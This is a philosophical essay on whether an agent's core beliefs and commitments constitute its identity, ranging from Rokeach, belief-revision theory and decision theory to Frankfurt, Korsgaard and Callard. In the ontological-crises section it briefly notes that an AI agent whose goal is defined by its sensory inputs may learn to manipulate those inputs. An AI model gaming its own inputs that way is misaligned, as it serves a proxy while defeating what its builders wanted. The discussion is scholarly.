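The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to rank all of a single person's beliefs. According to Psychology Roots' *Attitudes, Values, and Beliefs*, he started from the assumption that everyone has tens of thousands of beliefs, which vary in importance. He also assumed that the more important a belief is, the more it resists change, and the more other beliefs will change with it if it does change.

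He divided beliefs into five kinds, which the table lists from most to least central. Library of Professional Coaching's *The Authoritarian Personality* explains the reasoning behind most of them, and the training text *Five Types of Beliefs* gives examples.

| Kind of belief | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive and shared | Everyone takes it for granted | I live in the US |
| Primitive and unshared | The person's own conviction, whatever others think | I will be a famous writer someday |
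| Authority | Trust in a particular source of truth | I am a Jehovah's Witness |
| Derived | What a trusted source teaches | I am against blood transfusions |
| Inconsequential | Personal taste | Chocolate almond is the best flavour |

Ruth's Catholicism would probably be an authority belief, which would put it in the middle of the ranking, below her belief about where she lives. Her private sense that God heard her might rank higher, because she believed it whatever anyone else thought.

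The ranking is less convincing as a guide to action. A Jehovah's Witness's opposition to blood transfusions is a derived belief, second from the bottom, but it may determine whether she survives if she is bleeding badly after a car accident. Her higher-ranked belief that she lives in the US will hardly affect what she does.

### The three Christs of Ypsilanti

Rokeach's most famous study was about people's beliefs about who they are. He had tried a small version at home. Kaplan (2022) writes in *Three Christs of Ypsilanti* that Rokeach called each of his two young daughters by the other's name over dinner one evening, and within minutes they were crying.

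In July 1959 Rokeach brought together Clyde Benson, Joseph Cassel and Leon Gabor, three patients at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan who each believed that he was Jesus Christ. They slept in adjacent beds, shared a dining table and worked in the laundry. According to Christianity Today's *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (2011), a review of Rokeach's book about the study, his main purpose was to see how their delusions might change when they faced "the ultimate contradiction conceivable for human beings", more than one person claiming the same identity.

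He had some reason for hope. Kaplan retells Voltaire's story of Simon Morin, who thought he was Christ until he met another man in the madhouse with the same belief. The other man's folly struck Morin so strongly that he recognised his own, and the authorities let him out.

At Ypsilanti all three men agreed that there could be only one Jesus Christ, but none of them concluded that he was not the one. Joseph said the other two were insane, and cited their being in a mental hospital as proof. Clyde thought they were dead and that machines inside them did the talking. Leon called them "hollowed-out instrumental gods". He also told Rokeach that using one patient against another was "warped psychology".

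After a while Leon took a new name. Rokeach thought Leon was avoiding a quarrel, not giving up his delusion, and the new name still drew on other aspects of Christ's identity. Rokeach then sent the men letters in the names of authorities who existed only in their minds, including one who claimed to be Leon's wife. The men broke off contact when the letters challenged their delusions too much. The study ended in August 1961 with their beliefs unchanged. Rokeach later wrote that he had had no right to interfere in their lives around the clock, even in the name of science.

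Each man kept "I am Christ" and "there is only one Christ" by changing what he believed about the other two men, as Quine said people can do. This shows how far people with severe delusions can go to resist changing a belief, but three psychotic patients are poor evidence about anyone else. Rokeach made little use of his comparison group, three women with other beliefs.

The case is more useful for showing that a belief can be about who someone is without settling which individual he is. Leon's belief that he was Christ was about his own identity, it resisted everything that Rokeach tried, and he would certainly have endorsed it, but it was false. Believing he was Christ did not make him numerically the same person as Christ. If it had, the same belief would have made all three men Christ. The belief may still have been a large part of who Leon was in Schechtman's sense of characterization.

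### Does a central belief resist change?

Rokeach assumed that beliefs with more connections are harder to change. Political psychologists have since found ways to test this. In *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019) used seven waves of survey data from New Zealand to model political beliefs as a network. An attitude is central in this network if it has close connections with many others. They found that people's feelings about political groups and labels were more central than their positions on issues, by a large margin of about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Feelings about groups were also closer in the network to how people said they had voted. So a voter's attachment to the label "conservative" may be closer to the core of his politics than his opinion about taxes.

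In *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) ran three experiments, one with 890 American conservatives and two with about 1,300 American liberals each. They measured people's attitudes, tried to persuade them with arguments that appealed to their own moral values, and measured the attitudes again. Attitudes central to the network of attitudes did not appear to be harder to change.

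That is some evidence against Rokeach's assumption, though it does not refute it for beliefs like Ruth's. Agreeing a little more with a policy after reading an argument is a much smaller change than losing a religion. Also, a network of this kind shows which attitudes go together, but a given person may not hold one of those attitudes because of another. Still, the experiments give some evidence that in ordinary people, as in the treasurer, how strongly a belief resists change need not match how much else depends on it.

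### Epistemic entrenchment

Quine left the choice of which belief to give up mostly to our natural tendencies. In 1988 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed an exact way to describe that choice within belief revision theory, which studies how a rational agent should add and remove beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the dominant model, in which a set of sentences, K, represents the agent's beliefs and contains everything that follows logically from them. No actual person believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggests reading K as what her beliefs commit her to accepting.

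*Contraction* means removing a sentence from the belief set K without adding anything. It usually requires removing other sentences too, because those that remain may still imply the unwanted one. The agent therefore needs to know which beliefs to give up first. Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by entrenchment, with those more useful for inquiry and deliberation ranking higher. For example, a law of nature should usually outrank a single fact because it explains more.

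p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, and p ⊢ q means that p logically implies q. Gärdenfors gave five postulates for the entrenchment ordering.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If q is at least as entrenched as p, and r as q, then r is at least as entrenched as p | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r |
| Dominance | A sentence is at least as entrenched as anything that implies it | If p ⊢ q, then p ≤ q |
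| Conjunctiveness | "p and q" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts | p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q) |
| Minimality | If the agent's beliefs are consistent, the sentences she does not believe are exactly those at the bottom | If K is consistent, p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for all q |
| Maximality | Only logical truths are at the top | If q ≤ p for all q, then ⊢ p |

Dominance holds because an agent cannot give up a consequence and keep a belief that implies it, though she can give up the belief and keep the consequence. Conjunctiveness holds because she has to give up p or q to give up "p and q", and she will give up the less entrenched of the two.

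Dominance makes the top of Ruth's ordering an odd place to look for her identity. "God hears me" implies "God exists", which implies "something exists", so in the autumn "something exists" was at least as entrenched for her as either of the others. Beliefs become less specific higher in the ordering, and the very top contains only logical truths, which every agent in the model accepts.

### A worked contraction

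Suppose that Ruth tells her sister she has posted a cheque for part of the two thousand pounds. Her sister then believes three things:

- p: Ruth posted the cheque on Monday.
- If p then q: if she posted it on Monday, it has arrived.
- q: it has arrived.

Her husband says he has seen no envelope. She stops believing that the cheque has arrived, but she does not conclude that it has not, because he often misses things. She must also give up at least one of p and "if p then q", because together they imply q, that the cheque has arrived.

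The rule for contraction is that she keeps a belief r if she is more attached to "q or r" than to q alone, written q < (q or r). So she keeps p if q < (p or q). She keeps the conditional if q < (if p then q), because "q or (if p then q)" is logically equivalent to "if p then q". The numbers below rank her beliefs in two possible states of mind, with higher numbers for greater entrenchment.

| Sentence | She trusts Ruth more | She trusts the post more |
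|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 1 |
| If p then q | 1 | 2 |
| p | 2 | 1 |
| p or q | 2 | 1 |

If she trusts Ruth more than the post, "p or q" is more entrenched than q, so she keeps p. The conditional is only as entrenched as q, so she gives it up and now thinks that a letter posted on Monday may still be in the post. If she trusts the post more, the conditional is more entrenched than q, so she keeps it. "p or q" is then only as entrenched as q, so she gives up p and suspects that Ruth has not posted anything. She can never keep both p and the conditional, because "p or q" and "if p then q" are together equivalent to q, and by Conjunctiveness at least one of them must be no more entrenched than q. If both are only as entrenched as q, she loses both beliefs.

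One debatable consequence of the rule, called Recovery, is that an agent who removes a belief and then puts it back regains everything she lost. Suppose the sister trusts the post, gives up p, and then finds the envelope under a newspaper. Recovery requires her to believe again that Ruth posted it on Monday, though it may be postmarked Wednesday. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and later hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. It seems reasonable for him to believe only that she had a child, without again believing that she had a son and a daughter.

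Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a simpler rule that avoids Recovery. When giving up q, the agent keeps r only if r is more entrenched than q. But under this rule, giving up one belief can force the agent to give up an unrelated one. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she can give up the belief about the car and keep the one about Shakespeare, then giving up the belief about Shakespeare means also giving up the one about the car. This happens because the rule considers only how entrenched each belief is and ignores which beliefs depend on which.

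Neither rule depends on whether the agent acts on a belief or endorses it. Gärdenfors was asking which beliefs an agent should keep in order to understand the world, and for that purpose it does not much matter which are most her own.

### Changing beliefs and keeping goals

If an agent's beliefs and goals were entirely separate, she could change any number of beliefs without changing her final goals. That would help someone who holds that an agent's goals alone make her who she is. Standard decision theory describes agents in roughly this way. It represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and her preferences as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she prefers it. She chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the utility function.

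The delivery program from the first section, with its original goal of minimizing cost, illustrates this. A bridge route costs £40 if the bridge is open and £100 if it is shut, because the van has to turn back. The long way round always costs £60. If the program estimates a 90% chance that the bridge is open, the expected cost of the bridge route is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = £46, so it sends the van over the bridge. After a flood warning, it lowers its estimate to 30%. The expected cost is now 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = £82, so it sends the van the long way. The program's choice of route has changed, but its goal is the same.

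One could say, in the same terms, that Ruth still has the final goal of being close to God but now believes that there is no God. But she no longer wants that closeness, and she isn't frustrated at being unable to have it. The theory's defender can reply that closeness to God was never her final goal, and that she always wanted comfort, or to live a good life, and now has to find other means to it. That may be true, but the defender could say this whatever Ruth did, so it cannot be much evidence that her deepest goals survived.

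One participant in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* makes the related complaint that we infer an agent's values from its choices, then forget this and use the values to explain the choices. The same participant suspects that beliefs and values are the same type of thing, so that every change of belief is also a change of value, though often too small to affect behaviour. The participants describe much of the discussion as "creative speculation", and this claim seems too strong, since learning that a bus now leaves at ten past does not obviously change what anyone cares about. The dialogue is more convincing about another case, in which an agent's values depend on concepts that it has to abandon.

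### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that predicts and evaluates outcomes using an ontology, a model of the world and the things in it. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, and the agent then adopts a better model without those things, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis.

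His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Nobody has told it to want anything else, but it can no longer tell which states of the world it prefers.

One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate.

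He proposes instead to translate the old goal into the new model. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which states in the old model correspond to it, and with what probability. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that correspond to it:

New value of s = the sum, over all old states t, of (probability that s corresponds to t) × (old value of t)

The difficulty is finding the right correspondence, which de Blanc wants to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what their states are called. He therefore looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction that the new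 model gives directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and uses a computer to search for the translations that minimize the total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation the program found in ten attempts was as follows.

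| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new square 5 corresponds to the old square 4, so it gets the full value of 1 and the other squares get 0. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

The fit is imperfect because four squares cannot behave exactly like five. If the agent starts on the new square 4 and moves right, the detour through the old model correctly puts it on square 5. If it starts on square 2 and moves right, it should arrive on square 3, but the detour puts it on square 4 with a probability of about 72%.

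A different goal would have translated less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new square 2 a value of 1 and the new square 3 a value of about 0.5. Standing in the middle of the corridor would now half satisfy the agent, although no square had an intermediate value for it before. Whether it still has its old goal depends partly on what we choose to count as the same goal.

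De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. A more important limitation for Ruth is that the translation preserves the role that things play in the agent's predictions, which may not be what the agent cared about. In her old model of the world, she prayed and God calmed her. In her new one, she sits quietly for ten minutes and calms down. Calm now has most of the role in her predictions that God used to have, so a translation of this kind would have her pursue calm. The Ruth of last autumn would have said that this was not what she wanted.

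Beliefs and final goals are therefore separable when an agent learns something new about a world whose contents it already recognises, as when the delivery program is told about the flood. But this separation is incomplete when a change in belief removes something the goal was about. Ruth's loss of faith did this, and it changed her goals even though nobody set out to change them.

### What "fundamental" would have to mean

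To be plausible, the constitutive view must define a fundamental belief by more than how hard it is to give up. Otherwise, belief in arithmetic would define everyone, and the three men at Ypsilanti would be more securely themselves than the pacifist who listens to argument, even though his openness to persuasion does not make his conviction any less his own.

Dependence comes closer, but a fundamental commitment would have to be one that gives many of the agent's other goals their point, and that shows in what she does. When Ruth lost her faith, things she had been doing for decades, such as giving a tenth of her income to the parish, lost their point. The treasurer's opening balance doesn't play this role, because correcting it changes every later figure but not her reasons for keeping the accounts. The agent would also have to endorse the commitment. Otherwise, the gambler's urge to win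 back his money would qualify if it had taken over enough of his life.

On this reading, a factual belief can be fundamental only because an agent's values and goals depend on it. Being fundamental is also a matter of degree, since more or fewer of the agent's goals can depend on a commitment for their point. This fits the weak constitutive view but is harder to combine with the strong view, whose defenders would have to specify how many goals must lose their point before the original agent no longer exists.

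Ruth's commitments can also be described in two ways. She gave up her prayers partly because she could no longer say them sincerely, and she has always cared about honesty. If honesty was her deeper commitment, she kept it, and it is part of why she lost her faith. If her faith was deeper, she lost what was most fundamental to her. Both descriptions fit what she did that winter. A defender of the constitutive view therefore needs a way to choose between them without first deciding whether she is the same agent.

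## Whether commitments constitute the agent

One way to find out whether faith or honesty was Ruth's deeper commitment is to ask which she could not bring herself to act against. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that such inabilities show who a person is. Bernard Williams, Christine Korsgaard and Charles Taylor also tied a person's identity to what she cares about, though for different reasons. Together they make the best case for the constitutive view, but it is not always clear which form of it they defend.

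### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Frankfurt began with people who feel that their own desires act on them from outside. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls this second want a "second-order volition", meaning a want about which desire should move one to act. A person identifies with a desire when he has a second-order volition in its favour. The addict identifies with his desire to stay clean, so the craving is in one sense not his own. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, thinks this account rightly captures what makes something really one's own, which matters for freedom and responsibility. The account also offers an answer to the question James left open about what entitles a person to disown one of her own attitudes.

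In later essays, Frankfurt claimed that what people care about makes them who they are. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) reconstructs this view in stages before criticising it. Just as the essence of a triangle is whatever a triangle must have, the essence of a person's will consists of the choices he cannot make or cannot help making. But a man too frightened of heights to climb a ladder may hate this limitation, so an inability is part of who a person is only if he endorses it.

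In one of Frankfurt's examples, a mother decides after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot do it, and she may well be glad. If she could stop endorsing this inability whenever she liked, the inability would still be optional, so Frankfurt adds that she must be unable to help endorsing it. Giving up the child is then unthinkable for her, and so is trying to become a mother who could.

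Inabilities like this set the limits of a person's will. Frankfurt thinks that someone who could bring himself to do anything at all would have no essential nature as an agent. He wants to know what makes someone a particular person, so unlike Kant, he does not look for that nature in the capacity to reason, which everyone shares.

Frankfurt applies this to Agamemnon, the Greek commander who had to sacrifice his daughter at Aulis so his fleet could sail to Troy. His love for his daughter and his love for his army both defined him, so either choice meant betraying himself. Afterwards, Frankfurt says, "there is a sense in which the person he had been no longer exists". This comes close to the strong constitutive view, although "a sense in which" lets Frankfurt avoid fully committing to it.

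### Reasons to go on living

Williams asked what makes a person want a future at all. Many desires can't explain this, because they are conditional on the person being alive. Someone who wants a filling next week does not want to live until then just to have it. Williams calls a desire categorical if it does not depend on this condition and can itself give a person a reason to stay alive. A parent's wish to see her children grow up is an example.

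In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams introduces "ground projects". *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes a ground project, on his account, as a categorical desire that is closely related to the agent's existence, gives his life meaning, propels him into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish or grand, and it may require him to sacrifice himself. Williams thinks that if the question of whether someone's life has a point never comes up, that is a good sign that it does.

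Williams used this idea against moral theories that would have people drop their projects whenever the impartial good required it. He argued that if a project is what gives someone a reason to be in the world, it is unreasonable to expect her to give it up for the sake of that world's good order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in much of his work Williams tries to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects.

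Williams also says that most people have several connected projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them. Ruth's faith was her largest project, but she still has a nephew to help bring up and a sister she would miss.

### Acting under a description

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard says that an animal's desire is its will, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. The strength of the desire does not answer that question, so the person needs some principle for deciding which desires to act on. When she deliberates, it seems to her that something over and above her desires is choosing between them, and she regards the principle by which she chooses as expressing who she is.

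The principle a person acts on depends on her practical identity, which Korsgaard defines as a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Most people have a jumble of these. A woman may think of herself as a psychiatrist, a friend and a member of a religion, and each description gives her reasons and rules some things out. Being a psychiatrist, for example, rules out repeating what her patients tell her.

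Societies have thought of identity in different ways. Sin damages the identity of people who think of themselves as souls in the eyes of God, and dishonour damages the identity of a man who is defined by his reputation. In each case, there are things a person cannot do and still think of himself as the person he values being. To violate the most important of these identities is to be "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead", so the obligation not to do so is unconditional.

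Korsgaard thinks that all our practical identities are contingent except our identity as human beings. She argues that because a human being needs some practical identity to have reasons to act, anyone who takes her own reasons seriously must value being the kind of creature that needs one. A person can stop being a soldier or a Catholic and still act, but she cannot act if she stops valuing her own humanity.

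### Knowing where one stands

Taylor focuses more on how people tell what matters than on particular choices. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he says that knowing who one is means knowing where one stands. A person's identity consists of the commitments and attachments that let him judge what is good, what is worth doing and what he opposes. When someone says that being a Catholic or an anarchist defines him, he means that he is strongly attached to it, and also that without it he could not tell what a wide range of things meant to him.

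This describes some of what Ruth lost. She used to regard staying in her marriage as a sacrifice that God had seen and valued. During the winter, even with all the facts about the marriage, she might have had no way to decide whether staying had been an act of love or a waste of fifteen years.

Taylor thinks that people need some framework of this kind for what he calls strong evaluation, which is judging that some desires and ways of life are better than others regardless of what one happens to prefer. Simple choices of taste, such as which dessert to eat, do not require one. He would consider someone without such a framework to be deeply damaged as a person.

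### The argument they share

None of the four puts it quite this way, but they seem to share an argument:

1. An agent that acts for reasons needs a standpoint from which some considerations count as reasons and others do not.
2. This standpoint consists of commitments, and the agent cannot choose all of them from nowhere, because it would need a standpoint from which to choose.
3. Without that standpoint, there is no such agent.

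Therefore, an agent's commitments make it the agent it is.

The argument is that without commitments there would be no agent to find anything important. This is a stronger claim than that people's commitments matter a great deal to them.

### Whether an agent needs a standpoint

People often act without reflecting. When a child runs into the road, Ruth brakes without thinking about whether she is a careful driver. But she could explain afterwards why she braked, and she would mention something she cares about. The premise does not require her to have thought of it at the time.

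A man who follows whatever desire he has at the moment is a harder case. Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a "wanton". Korsgaard replies that a reflective person cannot be quite like this. If he acts on each desire as it comes, he is treating the fact that he wants something as a reason to do it, and that is a principle. This reply saves the premise by requiring very little of the agent's standpoint. A principle like "I do what I feel like" might be enough to act on, but it is hardly a deep commitment.

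Velleman discusses a different kind of person, whom the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott described as having a "False Self". Such a person laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. He acts to meet other people's expectations, but he doesn't admit this motive to himself, let alone endorse it. On Frankfurt's account, neither that motive nor the ones he pretends to have belong to his essential nature. Yet he is certainly an agent, and his trouble, as Velleman says, is that he controls himself too much.

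An agent needs something to rely on in deciding what to do, but he may not endorse it, and it may not define him. The standpoint that explains how he is able to act might be what he is least likely to mention in describing who he is.

### Whether an agent can choose its commitments

In the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?*, the philosopher Agnes Callard defends something like the second premise against the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thinks people pick up their values hastily, from parents and films, and ought to check them for consistency. Callard replies that inconsistency is a criticism only for someone who values consistency and is not questioning that value at the time. Descartes hoped to find one belief he could not doubt, but she thinks nobody could do the same for values. Hanson answers that we can question any value while holding some others fixed, as we do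 with beliefs.

Both seem right. Nobody can choose all her values at once, with no standpoint to choose from, but it does not follow that any particular value is impossible for her to change. Similarly, nobody can test Quine's whole web of beliefs at once, though any belief in it may have to be given up.

Frankfurt needs more than this, because he thinks some commitments are fixed for a given person. The mother cannot give up her child this afternoon, but perhaps she could a year later, if the child were ill and another family could pay for the treatment. Her having certain limits now does not show that she would be someone else if they changed. Velleman also notes a threat of regress. If an inability is hers only when she endorses it, her inability to change it would seem to need endorsing too, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a decisive endorsement "resounds" through all the higher levels.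 It may do so, but then the limit depends on the mother's whole-hearted commitment, and people can lose such commitments.

People can give up fundamental commitments for reasons. A pacifist who believes that killing is always wrong may read the history of a massacre, realize his view implies that the victims would have been wrong to kill their attackers even to save themselves, and conclude that he was mistaken. If the agent who held the old view ceased to exist when the new view formed, it is not clear that anybody changed his mind, because the agent who drew the conclusion would not be the one who had considered the evidence.

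A defender of the strong view could compare this to a committee that reasons well and votes to dissolve itself. The comparison shows that an agent could in principle reason its way out of existence. But the committee knows it is voting on whether to exist, whereas the pacifist is asking what to think about war. He expects to live with whichever answer he reaches, and perhaps to apologise to people he called murderers.

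The strong view would also give him a strange reason not to read the book, since reading it might end his existence. Some people avoid arguments because they fear what they might come to believe. But if the pacifist refuses to fight, it should be because killing is wrong, not because he wants to remain himself. Williams says that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he has to tell himself that morality permits him to prefer his wife. It would be just as odd for him to save her because he would otherwise stop being who he is.

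### Working towards values one does not yet have

Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) raises a different problem for the second premise. Suppose a man who is bored by opera takes a course on it because he suspects it is worth loving. If he only wanted to impress his employer, he could stop once he had learnt enough to do that. But he wants to care about opera for its own sake, and he cannot yet fully see why he should. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person does not yet properly have.

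She thinks valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. In her conversation with Hanson, she says she believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in it. Someone who values it is also inclined to do it and to have certain feelings about it, such as loss when he can't. The opera student may already believe opera is valuable and be working on acquiring the inclinations and feelings.

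A standpoint can therefore include more than settled commitments. The student's main reason for sitting through four hours of Wagner comes from a value he has mostly yet to acquire. A defender of the constitutive view can say that he already had some relevant commitment, perhaps to broadening his mind. Nora Ammann, who has written about how values change, considers a similar suggestion that people who come to love poetry have only found a new way of getting pleasure. She objects that this does not help predict what anyone will come to like. The claim that Ruth only ever wanted comfort has the same problem.

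She also points out that people meet situations they could not have imagined, so they cannot already have a view about all of them. If she is right, an agent with completely fixed values would often have no way to decide what it thought of something new, and being able to acquire values would be part of being an agent in a world like ours.

Aspiration is awkward for the strong view in particular. The student puts up with being bored because he thinks that *he* will enjoy opera one day. If a large enough change of values produced a new agent, a person who aspired to a very different life would be working for somebody else's benefit. Opera is a small part of most lives, but people also aspire to become parents, doctors and nuns.

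### From some standpoint to this standpoint

The third premise could mean that an agent must have some standpoint, or that an agent remains the same agent only if it keeps its particular standpoint and commitments. The first claim is plausible, and it is the one Korsgaard and Taylor argue for most directly. The strong view needs the second claim, which does not follow from the first. For example, a choir needs singers, but Ruth's parish choir is still the same choir even though it has replaced nearly all of its singers since she joined.

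Korsgaard's theory shows how hard it is to close this gap. She thinks the only practical identity nobody can give up is that of a human being who needs reasons. Everybody has that identity, so it cannot make Ruth a different agent from her priest. The identities that do distinguish Ruth, such as being a Catholic and a wife, are ones Korsgaard considers contingent. Wittgenstein's hinges raised the same difficulty, since we share most of the beliefs that are hardest to do without.

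Frankfurt holds that a person's essence consists of her own particular cares. He then has to show that losing them ends her, and Velleman objects that he gives neither an argument for this nor a convincing example. Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia at Aulis. But Agamemnon goes on to Troy and comes home ten years later, where his wife murders him to avenge their daughter. Her revenge falls on the right person only if he is still the man who sacrificed Iphigenia.

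Nothing in the story requires the reply that the human being survived but the agent did not. That reply also makes the revenge harder to understand, because she kills him for something he did as an agent.

The other accounts also seem to assume that someone is left, as James's defeated boxer was. Korsgaard's phrase "worse than dead" makes sense only if there is somebody for whom things are worse. Williams did not intend his account of ground projects as a theory of numerical identity. In *Interview with Bernard Williams* (2015), he says he finds the concept of personal identity less determinate than he once did, but he still holds that if a person is a particular thing, her identity should be that of her body.

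Frankfurt's and Korsgaard's examples are also limited because they involve people who act against commitments they still hold. Agamemnon betrays a love that he still has, and someone who is "worse than dead" in Korsgaard's sense has violated an identity under which she still values herself. An argument based on such cases cannot simply be transferred to people who give up their commitments. Ruth no longer values herself as a Catholic, so she violates nothing when she stays at home on Sunday. It might have been unbearable for her to renounce her faith under threat while she still believed. Losing it was sad, but it was not a betrayal.

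A person can violate an obligation once without losing the identity it depends on. In *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations*, Downing sets out the objection that someone could give nothing to the distant dying, feel bad about it, and remain himself in every sense that matters. Such a person might even say that his selfishness was typical of him. Korsgaard accepts that a practical identity can survive a few lapses, and thinks this is part of why people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves.

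### Why the strong view is tempting

Velleman makes much the same diagnosis as Schechtman, but in terms of a person's self-image. A self-image represents the person as one of the world's inhabitants, so it has to include whatever distinguishes him from the others. If it starts to break down, he may say that he no longer knows who he is, but nobody doubts that he is the same man.

Velleman holds that a person is connected to his past and future selves by being able to think of them from the inside. He remembers events as seen through his own eyes, and he makes plans that he expects to carry out himself. Neither requires him to keep his values. Ruth would not kneel at a confirmation now, but she can still remember her own as she saw it while kneeling.

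Velleman illustrates the confusion with a passage by the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who wrote that he was "essentially" a forty-year-old man with two ageing parents and two small boys. Velleman points out that Wolff had since reached his sixties and his children had grown up. The example is a little unfair to Frankfurt, who would count Wolff's love for his children as essential, not their ages. But people also fall out with their parents and fall in love with someone new, and they seem to survive these changes.

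Velleman suspects that we believe in an essential self because we would like to have one. People are often angry with those they love and may fear what the anger could do, so it would be comforting if their love were part of their essential nature. Velleman recalls Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father and fell ill because he treated the hatred as foreign to him. Frankfurt recommends that people torn between two desires side with one and treat the other as an outlaw. Velleman thinks this is too close to what made the Rat Man ill, and that the Rat Man needed to accept that he had both feelings.

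This explains why Frankfurt's view is attractive but does not show that it is false, since people sometimes wish for things that are true. It is also less effective against Korsgaard and Taylor, who argue from what it takes to deliberate or to judge what matters, not from a picture of an undivided self.

There may still be a literal sense in which a commitment is essential to someone. *How Might I Have Been?* (Cooper) uses counterpart theory to make sense of Frankfurt's account. On this theory, something might have happened to you if it happens, in some other possible world, to a person who resembles you in the ways that matter. If being Deaf is one of the ways that matter for a Deaf woman, no hearing person in another possible world counts as her, so it is true to say that she could not have been hearing. This helps explain what people mean when they call being Deaf or gay essential to who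 they are. But it concerns how a life might have gone from the start, and does not settle whether a devout person could still exist after losing her faith.

### Changing one's values and having them changed

Suppose two pacifists come to believe that some wars are just. One changes his mind gradually over three years of reading and arguing. An army recruiter slips the other a pill that produces the same belief by morning. They end up with the same values, and neither has changed more than the other. Yet many people would feel that something happened to the second man's identity that did not happen to the first's.

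Callard similarly distinguishes taking a pill to change a belief, if such pills existed, from asking whether the belief is true. She says a person's values can change in many ways, but the person changes them herself only when she is trying to appreciate things more fully for what they are worth. Callard thinks people do this by adding values, and that old ones may fade as a result. Hanson objects that this is too narrow, since someone can also choose new friends because he expects to become more like them, or back away from a value when he sees where it leads. But when Callard asks him about a large change in his own values, he says he came to care less about the usual markers of status and more about other kinds of success, which fits her account fairly well.

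Ammann classifies changes by how the new values are related to the old ones:

| Kind of change | What happens | Her example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue | Anna stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about the moral status of animals |
| Development | A new value joins the old ones | Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion as well |
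| Refinement | An old value becomes more detailed or precise | Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones |

An agent can survive the replacement of a commitment as well as its development or refinement. Nobody thinks that Anna died when she became a vegetarian. A refinement can also disrupt a life more than a replacement does. If Clara is a lobbyist, she may lose her job and most of her friends because of her new idea of honesty, while Anna only has to change what she eats.

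Ruth's change fits more than one of these descriptions. She replaced one view of prayer, that it was the most important part of her day, with another, that it is not worth doing. But if honesty led her there, she may also have refined her idea of honesty, as Clara did. Callard might say that Ruth's values changed without Ruth changing them, because she never set out to lose her faith. The change was still more her own doing than if she had taken a pill.

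How a change happens seems to matter more than how large it is in deciding whether the new values are an agent's own. Korsgaard says in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person who changes herself may keep the continuity that identity needs even if she becomes very different, whereas someone changed entirely by outside forces may not. This would explain why the two pacifists seem to differ. Accepting it also means giving up the idea that any particular set of commitments is essential, because the pacifist who argues his way to a new view can replace as many as he likes.

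I find it harder to accept that the drugged man is numerically someone else. If the pill wore off after a month, he would be horrified to learn that he had enlisted, and a doctor who gave him an antidote would be treating a patient, not bringing a man back into existence. The recruiter took away his say in what he came to believe.

### The form that survives

The weak constitutive view is plausible. An agent's commitments determine what it treats as a reason, and so what sort of agent it is. When Ruth lost her faith, some considerations that used to move her stopped being reasons for her at all, which does not happen when someone changes jobs. Korsgaard and Taylor also give good grounds for thinking that an agent who lost every commitment and gained no new ones would no longer be an agent.

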